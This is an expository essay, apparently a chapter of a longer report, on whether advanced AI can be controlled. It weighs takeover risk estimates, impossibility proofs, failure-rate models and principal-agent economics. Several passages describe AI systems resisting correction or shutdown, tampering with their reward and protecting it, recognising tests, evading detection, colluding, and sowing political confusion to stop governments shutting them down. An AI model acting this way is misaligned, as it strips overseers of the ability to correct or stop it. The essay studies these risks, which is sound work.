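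The agent's goals may not be the ones its developers intended. Developers can't write down everything they care about, so in training they reward something they can measure. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the argument as a whole but gives examples of how this goes wrong. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Researchers call this *reward misspecification*, because the agent was given the wrong reward. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, because the reward was sensible but the agent learned a goal that matched it only in training.

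Some things are useful for almost any goal. An agent trying to cure cancer and one trying to make paperclips would both do better with more money, more computers and nobody interfering. Neither can do anything if it is switched off. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, because agents with very different goals would want the same means. If it holds, people can predict something about an agent's behavior without knowing its final goal.

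A paperclip maker that plans ahead has a reason to stop people from correcting its goal, since a different goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable agent with bad objectives would work against the people trying to contain it, and if it won, nobody could fix the original mistake.

An AI doesn't have to hate people to take control from them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, describes a system given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. In his example, a moderately intelligent system would decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could have a better world to live in. But Hinton thinks that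 even a benevolent system, if it were much smarter than people, would often take control from them because "that's the way to get stuff done".

### Why control comes before everything else

AI developers can make many kinds of mistakes, including some nobody has thought of yet. Those who hold this view treat control as the key variable because it helps with all of them. As long as people can stop a system and change it, they can fix mistakes they didn't predict.

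Karl von Wendt, who has written about AI risk for scientists and politicians outside the field, points out that nobody at the start of the industrial age knew how carbon dioxide would affect the climate. Even a careful list of things for industry to avoid would have left out carbon dioxide. Values also change: many people accepted slavery for most of history, and a powerful AI system built to preserve the values of 1700 would presumably still defend it.

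A made-up example shows how much correction could reduce the risk. Suppose developers build ten generations of AI, each with a 20 percent chance of containing a mistake that would eventually cause a catastrophe. If people can't correct any of these mistakes, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If they find and fix 95 percent of them in time, it is about 10 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). To do as well without correction, developers would have to cut their error rate from 20 percent to 1 percent, which would require avoiding even kinds of errors they had never heard of.

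This calculation overstates how well control works, because some mistakes are harder to fix than others. A system with badly wrong goals has more reason to resist repair than one with a harmless quirk, so control may be weakest against the most dangerous mistakes. If people fix only half of the dangerous mistakes, the chance of catastrophe rises to 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

People also have to use the control they have. A coal-fired power station won't resist if someone turns it off, and people have known about its effect on the climate for decades. (Its owners may resist, and von Wendt mentions their lobbying.)

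### Who holds this view now

Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

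Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems are pursuing goals and are in charge on Earth, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody did.

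In the same lecture, he compared the chance of a takeover within three years to a coin flip. The other estimates in the table come from an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*.

| Event | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover within one year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Takeover within one year | Developers take no precautions that slow them down much | Significantly more than 10% |
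| Takeover within three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Superintelligence within one year | No slowdown | About one in three |

These are personal judgments, but they are at least consistent with each other. A 50 percent chance over three years is about 21 percent a year if the risk is constant, and Christiano expects much of it to come later. The one-third figure is conditional on nobody slowing down, while the 10 percent includes the possibility that somebody will, so the 30 percent obtained by dividing 10 percent by one third is not a valid estimate of the chance that superintelligence leads to takeover.

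Christiano's estimates are much higher than Carlsmith's figure of more than 10 percent, which covered almost fifty years, mainly because of how fast he thinks AI could progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as worrying most, in the very short term, about the automation of AI research. If AI does more of the work of improving AI, progress could accelerate sharply, and he thinks it quite likely that people would lose control at some point. According to Patel, Christiano believes that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. Christiano also doubts that tests would give enough warning, because AI systems can recognize when they are being tested.

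Christiano's other reason is that companies may be unable to stop. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thinks developers' security is too weak to prevent theft. If a company paused for safety, an adversary might steal its models and race ahead. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that his view was not widely held.

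This part of his case depends little on the goals of AI systems. Better security and a credible way to pause would lower his estimate even if researchers learned nothing new about alignment. The estimate also allows almost no chance of recovery, because he doesn't count an event as a takeover if people could still take back control.

Hinton stressed at the same event that being intelligent is very different from "wanting what we want", and that training a system to give answers people like doesn't ensure that it pursues the goals they intended. He thinks greater intelligence might make AI safer if its main aim were people's well-being, but that at present its main aim is to achieve whatever goal it has. He compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel, whereas Christiano talks mostly about the brakes. Hinton wants the government to have independent evaluators test models.

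Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and led the *International AI Safety Report*, goes further in thinking that humanity is already losing control of the technology, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he described AI agents that had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He added that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions, and say they are locked in a race. Agents that disobey instructions fit the EU Code's definition of loss of control better than the stricter one in Bengio's report.

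*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, argues that when the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown, people should avoid experiments that could be catastrophic. The paper also notes that some people, including those who want AI to replace humanity, might release self-preserving AI on purpose. Precaution is a good reason to take loss of control seriously, but it can't show that this is the *main* danger, because a terrorist group with obedient AI could also cause extreme harm, and the likelihood of that is unknown too.

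### "Uncontrollable AI" instead of superintelligence

Christiano and Hinton both talk about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Von Wendt proposes talking instead about "uncontrollable AI", which he defines as AI that can get around or defeat nearly everything people do to correct its decisions or limit its influence. He describes the conflict as a game in which the AI system works towards one state of the world, while people want another and try to stop it. The system wins if it brings about its target state anyway.

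To win, the system needs only the skills that matter in that game. One that was brilliant at planning and manipulating people might win even if it couldn't fold a shirt. Similarly, Carlsmith's strategic systems have to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring power.

*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's description of what such a game might look like. An AI system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, it could spread confusion, so that ordinary people couldn't tell whether AI was causing the problem or whether a government or company was abusing AI. The system would have to be very good at politics but not better than people at physics.

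Von Wendt also thinks his term is more persuasive. "Superintelligence" is vague, reminds people of science fiction, and can lead them to think AI is safe until it matches the human mind in every respect. Some leading companies are openly trying to build AGI, but few developers would defend building something uncontrollable. Von Wendt suggests banning such systems unless their developers can prove them beneficial.

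The term is useful for modelling because it separates loss of control from catastrophe. Von Wendt allows that an uncontrollable system with the right goals might be good for humanity, though he doubts it. But uncontrollability is hard to measure, because it depends on who would win a conflict that hasn't happened yet between the system and opponents who may be better prepared by then. The term also doesn't cover passive loss of control, as at the port whose manager could switch off the AI but never will.

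### Whether training produces lasting goals

The argument requires AI systems to have goals that last long enough to be worth fighting people for, and it isn't obvious that they will. A typical agent gets its objective from a user and may drop it once the task is done. Seizing the power grid would take too long to help with a short task such as booking a flight. Thorstad mentions in passing that many arguments about power-seeking assume that AI systems have goals and try to optimize them.

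People who hold this view can reply that some tasks may be long. A company that wants an agent to run a business for ten years is asking for a persistent goal, and the trouble in Hinton's example comes from a goal that people assigned. Training might also produce a lasting desire for high scores. A system could usually satisfy that desire by cheating, which is much less ambitious than taking over the world. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a system able to tamper with its own reward would get the most reward by doing so and then protecting itself, since people might otherwise stop the tampering.

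Thorstad's main objection concerns how misaligned a system would have to be. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would hardly threaten civilization. To cause a catastrophe, a system must give far too little weight to whether it disempowers humanity, or so much weight to another goal that the goal outweighs the harm. He argues that agents with buckets on their heads are too simple to show that training will produce goals that bad. Language models have learned a good deal about human morality. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

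That answer is weak evidence because the model was only answering a question, and, as Thorstad notes, a system that wanted to disempower humanity wouldn't announce it. Hinton's example already assumes that a smart system would understand what people meant, so the question is whether it would care. Thorstad's point about simple systems has also become weaker since his paper appeared in June 2026, because the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face a month later were not simple. His point about degree still stands, since being willing to hack a company is far less extreme than being willing to disempower everyone.

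Carlsmith (2025) makes a different objection in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". Developers would need a system to behave safely only in the situations it actually meets, for long enough to help them make the next generation safe. This is easier than giving it perfect goals for every imaginable situation. But the situations a very capable system meets may include a real opportunity to take over, which developers can't safely rehearse.

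### Whether goals lead to a takeover

Even a system with lasting and badly chosen goals might not try to take over. Thorstad separates three claims that other writers often run together:

- Power would help most agents to achieve their goals.
- Most agents would pursue power.
- Most agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument needs the last claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the first. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

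A theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 seemed to support a stronger claim. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among nine others. If nobody knows anything about the agent's values, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, so there is a 90 percent chance it would rather keep running.

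Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 91 states out of 100, the same reasoning gives a 91 percent chance that the agent would prefer to go there. If that reasoning is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a sensible agent would see little difference between these states, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

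He also points out that someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most of these options are crimes, but it wouldn't be luck if the person helped, because people's values aren't chosen at random. This is a convincing objection to the theorem. It is less reassuring about AI, because training could consistently push goals in a bad direction without being random.

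Tarsney defends part of the argument. In his model, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes. He proves that, on several ways of making this precise, an agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to choose more power as less. But he also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of options. With ten possible outcomes, suppose an agent must choose between two abilities:

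- It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely.
- It can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the other nine at about 8 percent each.

An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should rule that one out, which guarantees it a good result. If it raised the chance of a good outcome instead, it would have a 92 percent chance of a good result. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise the chance of that outcome, which gives it a 25 percent chance of a good result, compared with 11 percent if it rules out a different outcome. Neither ability is simply "more power", so predicting which one an agent will choose requires knowing something about its goals.

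This problem mostly disappears when an agent can get nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most agents of the kind he models, unless they expected to do very well without it or to lose a great deal by trying to get it. In a world where nobody can dominate, knowing that power is useful might not help people much in predicting what AI would do. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open whether alignment will be hard.

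He also leaves for later research the question of when an agent would risk a takeover that might fail. Roughly, if success is worth 1 to the agent, failure 0, and not trying some value *b* in between, an agent that maximizes expected value will try whenever its chance of success is greater than *b*. A fairly content agent, with *b* at 0.9, needs a better than 90 percent chance, while one with *b* at 0.1 will try at anything above 10 percent.

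Human control therefore affects both how many agents attempt a takeover and how many of those succeed. Suppose agents' values of *b* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all of them judge their chances correctly. If an attempt has a 60 percent chance of success, 60 percent of agents will try and 36 percent will take over. If people halve the chance of success to 30 percent, only 30 percent will try and 9 percent will take over. A model that kept the share of attempts at 60 percent would predict that 18 percent take over, and so would miss a third of the reduction from better control (9 of 27 percentage points). Conversely, if AI becomes so capable that success is almost certain, nearly every agent of this kind will try.

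## The case that advanced AI cannot be controlled

If halving an AI system's chance of success can cut the number of takeovers by three quarters, control is worth improving. But some researchers think that people will eventually lose control of sufficiently advanced AI whatever they do. If they are right, P(L) is 1, and the formula for total risk reduces to P(X | L), the chance that catastrophe follows loss of control. A model would not need control as an input, and the only decision left would be whether to build the systems at all.

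### Yampolskiy's four types of control

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks people will eventually have to face it. He distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

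- *Explicit control*: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- *Implicit control*: the car stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
- *Aligned control*: the car guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
- *Delegated control*: the car doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

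As the car relies more on its own judgment, bad orders can do less harm, but the passenger has less say. Yampolskiy thinks both extremes are unacceptable, because explicit control lets people give foolish or malicious orders and delegated control leaves every decision to the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would no longer be us, and might decide that humanity should stop having children. He thinks implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

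He also offers a paradox against explicit control. Suppose someone gives an AI system the order "Disobey!" Obeying the order would require disobeying it, so the system can't follow it. No system can therefore follow every possible order. This is true, but it shows very little about useful control. Armies function even though soldiers can't follow that order either. A car that followed every other order, and responded to this one by asking what the passenger meant, would be controllable in every way the passenger cared about.

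The trade-off is a more serious argument, but the four types describe how a system interprets orders, and control also includes being able to correct or stop it. A passenger on the way to the gym still has control if she can cancel the trip. The car could use its own judgment nearly all the time and still have a brake handle that always works. Control then depends on whether the handle would work on a system that was much cleverer than the passenger and didn't want her to pull it, which can't be determined from the four types.

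Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from other fields. One is that a regulator can't be perfect if it acts only in response to errors, because without errors it would have no information to act on. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating only after the room has become too cold, so it can't keep the temperature perfectly constant, though it keeps it steady enough for most people.

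Yampolskiy writes that where existential impacts are possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He expects people to achieve a "probabilistically safe" system at best, and he doesn't think that is enough. But requiring a zero chance of extinction would rule out every option, including a world without advanced AI, because asteroids and pandemics could still kill everyone. AI might help to prevent some of those disasters. Yampolskiy also allows that a system which gave up some capability in return for some control could be very beneficial and present "only a limited degree of risk", which people could compare with other limited risks.

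Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when he says that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable, and that those who want to build superintelligence should have to show it. That requirement is a sensible rule for developers, but the lack of a demonstrated solution is weak evidence that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes Christiano's view that early failures to solve a problem reveal little about its difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility.

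### The halting problem

Some computer scientists think they have proved that advanced AI cannot be controlled. Their proof starts from the fact that some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts to ten finishes, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number never does. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will finish. Suppose somebody had a checker that could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and finishes if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

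Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this to AI. They imagine a checker that decides whether a program will harm people, and give it a program with two steps:

1. Run some other program, which is harmless in itself.
2. When that program finishes, harm people.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee to contain a superintelligence, which they assume could run any program. One such program would first run a second program and then harm people, so it would do harm only if the second program finished. A method that could always tell whether a program will harm people could therefore also tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

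One reply is that engineers don't need to check every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares the problem to mathematics, where no method can prove or disprove every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can write programs that are easier to check, and could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

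Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard the problem is with a family of extremely simple machines that have five internal states. When they wrote, about 40 of these machines appeared to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group of professional and amateur mathematicians settled every case without needing a general method for all programs, so the example now supports the other side of the argument.

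Alfonseca and colleagues also set a demanding standard for containment, under which the operators must stop the AI from acting whenever it would do harm and *allow it to act otherwise*. Operators who blocked every action would fail this standard, even though they prevented all harm. Operators could refuse to run any program that came without a proof of safety. The theorem shows that they would lose some harmless programs this way, but not that perfect safety is impossible.

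In the newest version of the argument, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if no such number exists, which mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century but never proved. A gatekeeper who watches long enough can catch every program that opens the safe, but no finite set of rules can certify every program that never will.

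Pérez-Acle gives no probability of harm, because his theorems concern the worst case. After simulating 2.2 million random programs, he concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning it mostly comes from programs designed to cause it. This is less reassuring if a misaligned AI writes the programs. But a gatekeeper can still reject any program it can't check, so a hostile author would mainly make the assistant less useful.

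A deadline also helps, because if a program must finish within a fixed number of steps, a checker can run it in isolation for that long and observe what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker will need nearly all of the permitted time for some programs, so checking a program can take about as long as running it.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that a typical neural network does a fixed amount of computation each time it runs, so it always finishes. Somebody could in principle test it on every possible input, but even an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values. Agents that run a model repeatedly may never finish unless somebody limits the number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter that uses a judge program to check each output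 and, if the judge rejects it, substitutes a safe one. The filter would be only as good as the judge, and they regard defining the judge as the main difficulty.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, likewise proves that no general method can decide whether an agent modified by hackers will ever resist correction, but that checks over a limited period are feasible. He also designs an agent with five goals in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large side effects and, last, do the task. If the agent learns these goals with only small errors, the chance that it violates a safety condition stays below a limit that shrinks with the errors. Nayebi calls the remaining problem an ordinary one of machine learning, which sounds optimistic because it includes getting the agent to behave well in situations unlike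 its training.

All these replies describe systems that developers could build, but developers mostly train today's leading models on huge amounts of data and then try to find out what they have made. This is nearly the opposite of writing a program that people can check. CSER also warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

### Whether machines' needs would win out

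Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has tried to explain Landry's work to AI researchers, argue that even an aligned superintelligence would eventually destroy all biological life. They call the process *substrate needs convergence*, where the substrate is the physical material the AI runs on. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (Petillo, 2024) sets out the argument in nine steps without endorsing it.

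An advanced AI would consist of a vast number of parts, including programs, computers and factories, that repair, replace and upgrade one another. Neither people nor the AI could foresee all the effects of these changes. Some changes would happen to make a part better at surviving, growing or copying itself, and those changes would spread whether or not they served the AI's goals. Over time the parts would increasingly create the physical conditions they need, which are bad for people. Making silicon chips, for example, takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. Machines would not die without the living world, so they lack the reason people have to protect it. The AI could therefore wipe out humanity without planning to.

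This could happen in principle, and it differs from the danger of a system with bad goals. The weak point is the fifth step, that an AI would need more control over its own parts than any system can have. Petillo does not prove this. When a reader asked for the proof, a defender replied that people first had to understand the argument's overall shape, which had taken several long calls with the few who managed it.

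Without the fifth step, the argument shows only that selection favors harmful variants. Suppose a harmful variant grows 10 percent faster per generation than the parts around it, and starts as one part in a million. If nobody interferes, it makes up half the population after about 145 generations. Now suppose the AI finds and removes 15 percent of the harmful parts in each generation. The variant then shrinks relative to the rest by 6.5 percent per generation (1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935). Any removal rate above about 9 percent would make it shrink. Selection would also favor variants that were harder to find, so the removal rate might fall. The AI could therefore fail to contain the variant, but the fifth step requires this failure to be inevitable.

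Petillo compares the harmful parts to cancer cells. The immune system suppresses most of them, but some survive and kill the patient. But whales have far more cells than people and don't get correspondingly more cancer, so defenses can improve as a system grows.

In the discussion below Petillo's summary, one reader pointed out that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, using backups that cancel small errors before they build up. A defender replied that Boeing had tightened its procedures after two fatal crashes, and then a door came off one of its aircraft in flight. The case shows that failures happen where nobody thought to look. But regulators then grounded similar aircraft until inspectors had checked them, so this error led to corrections instead of building up until every plane failed.

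*Fundamental Controllability Limits* (Ellen) defines "long term" as forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice. A later page, *Limits to Control* (Ellen, 2025), defines a fundamental limit as an absolute one that doesn't depend on practical obstacles. Such a limit could be real and still leave open whether people keep control for ten years or ten thousand.

### A yearly chance of failure

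Alfonseca and colleagues concede that the best case is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful, which is far from zero control. Yampolskiy quotes a stricter test from Yudkowsky, which requires an impossibility proof to show that nobody can keep the total chance of failure low over many rounds of self-modification. Neither the "disobey" paradox nor the halting problem shows this, though the fifth step of Landry and Ellen's argument might if someone proved it.

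If people have the same chance *p* of permanently losing control each year, the probability that they keep it for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for two constant rates and three changing ones, all of them invented.

| Yearly chance of losing control | Control lasts 50 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 0.61 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| 0.1% every year | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0 |
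| 1% at first, falling by a twentieth each year | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1% in year 1, 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3, and so on | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 0.1% at first, doubling every ten years | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

If the yearly chance of losing control stays constant at any level above zero, people eventually lose control, so in that sense the pessimists are right. But the arguments about paradoxes and programs don't require the chance to be constant. If it starts at 1 percent and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, the yearly chances add up to only 20 percent over all time. Control then has an 82 percent chance of lasting forever, even though some risk remains every year.

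In the fourth row, the rate falls too slowly for that, so people are certain to lose control eventually. But the probability that they still have control would take about 10³⁰ years to fall to one half, and the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old. A proof that control must eventually fail could therefore be correct but have no practical importance.

The last row is closest to what Yampolskiy expects, because he thinks control declines as AI becomes more capable. Its failure rate starts at a tenth of the first row's, but its chance of failure over 50 years is almost as high, and failure is practically certain within a century. His case is much stronger as a prediction that the rate will rise than as a proof that it can't be zero. Whether the rate rises also depends on people, who can limit how capable their systems are and how quickly they replace them.

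If the rate falls as in the third row, about half of all the risk comes in the first 14 years, so early precautions matter most. Halving the starting rate to 0.5 percent would raise the chance of keeping control forever from 82 to 90 percent. Waiting 14 years before building the systems would have about the same effect if the rate fell because of research that people could do in the meantime, but no effect if it fell only because people learned from running the systems.

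The rate would also have to keep falling from one generation of AI to the next. If every new generation started again at 1 percent, developers who replaced their systems every year would stay in the first row of the table.

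## The case that existing ways of managing agents carry over

If the yearly chance of losing control has to keep falling, people will need ways of managing AI that improve with experience. Some economists and computer scientists think people already have them. Shareholders control executives and voters dismiss governments, despite knowing far less than the people they oversee. These arrangements often work badly, but the people who rely on them don't usually end up powerless. On this view, P(L) is low, at least for losses that nobody can reverse, and the most useful work is adapting and strengthening existing institutions.

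### The principal-agent problem

Economists call someone who acts for another person an *agent* and the other person the *principal*. A *principal-agent problem* arises when the agent has its own interests and the principal can't fully observe what it does. For example, a manager who runs a warehouse for an absent owner might sell some of the stock and keep the money.

Suppose the manager gains 100 by diverting stock if nobody notices, and loses 150 if the owner finds out. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected value of diverting stock is:

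(1 − *p*) × 100 − *p* × 150 = 100 − 250*p*

If the chance of detection is 50 percent, the manager's expected gain from stealing is −25, so a manager who cares only about money stays honest. If it is 30 percent, the expected gain is +25, and he steals. The owner can deter him without knowing as much about warehouses as he does, as long as she catches him more than 40 percent of the time and enforces the penalty. This is why people can often manage agents who are cleverer than they are.

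The calculation depends on conditions that are easy to overlook when the agent is a person. The table starts with a 50 percent chance of detection and changes one condition at a time.

| Situation | Value of diverting stock |
|---|---|
| The audit works and the manager pays the penalty | −25 |
| The owner understands only half of what the audit turns up, so detection falls to 25% | +37.5 |
| The manager loses the stock if caught but doesn't mind the penalty | +50 |
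| The courts can make him pay only 70% of the time, and otherwise he keeps the stock | +12.5 |

Monitoring therefore has to produce evidence the principal can understand. The penalty must be something the agent cares about, and the institution that imposes it must be stronger than the agent.

How often the owner must catch the manager also depends on how much the manager could gain. If he could gain 10,000 instead of 100 and the penalty stayed at 150, the owner would have to catch him 98.5 percent of the time to deter him. If he could take over the courts as well as the warehouse, he would face no penalty for succeeding. Ordinary institutions are therefore much better suited to deterring theft than a takeover.

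### Hanson's outside view

The economist Robin Hanson wrote *An Outside View of AI Control* in 2017. An outside view predicts a new case from similar past cases instead of from its own details. Hanson imagines a mostly peaceful world in which software does nearly all jobs and progress comes from many small innovations in many places. He leaves out the scenario where one AI system suddenly improves itself far beyond all others, which he considers unlikely.

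In the world Hanson describes, most software has a narrow task, and the main dangers are that it does the task badly or that somebody hostile takes it over. A system that pursues the wrong goal very effectively is dangerous mostly in broad tasks such as investment, management, law and government, so people would know where to concentrate their efforts. Failures would also mainly hurt those involved. Investors who let an AI run their company, for example, might lose their money, so they would have good reason to watch it.

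Hanson thinks people learn to control things mainly by using them. Someone a thousand years ago could have thought hard about how to control a modern government agency without achieving much, and it wasn't too late to work on the problem once such agencies existed. People eventually developed methods such as property rights, constitutions and democracy. Hanson expects advanced software to use versions of these to control other software, and hopes that people can share the protection. A law that stops software from stealing from software might also stop it from stealing from people.

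Hanson estimated that AI of this kind was several centuries away, which now looks far too long. His argument about institutions doesn't depend on that date, but it does depend on how fast institutions can react. He thought an AI economy might double every month. If a legislature took two years to pass a law, the economy would double 24 times in the meantime, growing to nearly 17 million times its original size. Hanson accepts that people who don't speed up face larger risks unless they find faster allies, and he expects them to copy most of their control methods from software. In his scenario, software runs the institutions that protect people, so people need the software to have some reason to keep including them.

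Hanson also argues that failures of control usually produce waste. He says large organizations lose a bigger share of their output to parasites and comfortable jobs than small ones do, but people still get more of what they want from the large ones. He has used this argument against Paul Christiano, objecting that a catastrophe seemed to require agents to take far more from their principals than economists have ever observed. Christiano replied that agents could take a normal amount and still end up with most of the power.

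A simple model shows how both could be right. Suppose people own everything and their wealth doubles each month, but AI agents keep a tenth of people's gains and invest that share equally well. People's share of total wealth shrinks by 5 percent a month. After 14 months, they are about 8,000 times richer than at the start and own 49 percent of the world. Hanson would call this a success, and it would be one if the agents never used their 51 percent against people. He also thinks most agency costs are losses that no one receives, in which case the agents' share would grow much more slowly.

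Research on principals and agents can't settle which of them is right about AI. It measures what agents extract while they do their jobs, and seldom examines what they do with the proceeds. Most of the models also assume that courts can enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. That knowledge might be missing if a government rewarded an AI system for removing carbon dioxide from the air, thinking only of machines that capture it, when the system had found a chemical reaction that would also kill everyone. An economist could easily write a model in which the government's reward leads to its own destruction. Few have done so, because the result follows immediately from what the model assumes. Models in which the principal is less rational than the agent are also very rare.

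The research finds that agents can take more when their tasks are complicated and hard to observe, and less when they compete with each other. AI could have both effects, since its work may be hard to follow but a company can easily replace one copy with another.

### Whether less intelligent things can control more intelligent ones

Geoffrey Hinton doubts that human experience offers much reassurance that people can control a more intelligent AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that a mother controlled by her baby was "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025). He wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it cares for people as a mother cares for her child. He was still making this argument in 2026, and TechCentral.ie quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't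 fire your mother".

A baby can't correct or stop its mother, though. It gets what it needs because she wants to look after it, and if she decides it has had enough milk, it can only cry. In the terms used here, this is an example of alignment with very little control.

*Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* (Bowkis, 2025) offers a counterexample to a similar, earlier remark by Hinton. Countries and large companies can do things that no individual can, including enormous damage, yet people mostly manage to direct them. But Bowkis concedes that people do this by getting one powerful body to act against another. They need a government to make a company behave better, as when the European Union regulates social media companies, and they may need other governments to improve a government's behavior.

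Bowkis suggests doing the same with AI. In a method called *debate*, two equally capable systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. This should reward honesty if a lie is harder to defend than to expose, but the judge also has to be able to follow the argument.

Companies and governments are also easier to control because they consist of people. Suppose a fraud needs the help of 100 employees, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 87 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If 100 copies of one AI model did the same work and all made the same choice, the chance would be 2 percent. Using several different models would help, unless they learned to cooperate.

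Political history also has many agents who got rid of their principals. The sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys and trained them as soldiers, called mamluks, partly because men with no family or local allies seemed likely to be loyal. In 1250 a group of mamluks killed the sultan, and mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed only 32.

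These figures don't measure how often agents rebel, because they include only leaders who fell, and many countries have kept their armies under civilian control for generations. But the insiders who succeeded needed only soldiers who would follow them and nobody strong enough to punish them. They didn't have to be more intelligent than the leaders they removed. Principals have a good record of managing agents when they are backed by something stronger than the agent, but a much worse one when the agent is the strongest party in the country.

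### Whether AI is easier to control than people

AI developers can do things to their systems that sultans could not do to their soldiers. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Byrnes (2023) quotes their main arguments and disputes several in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

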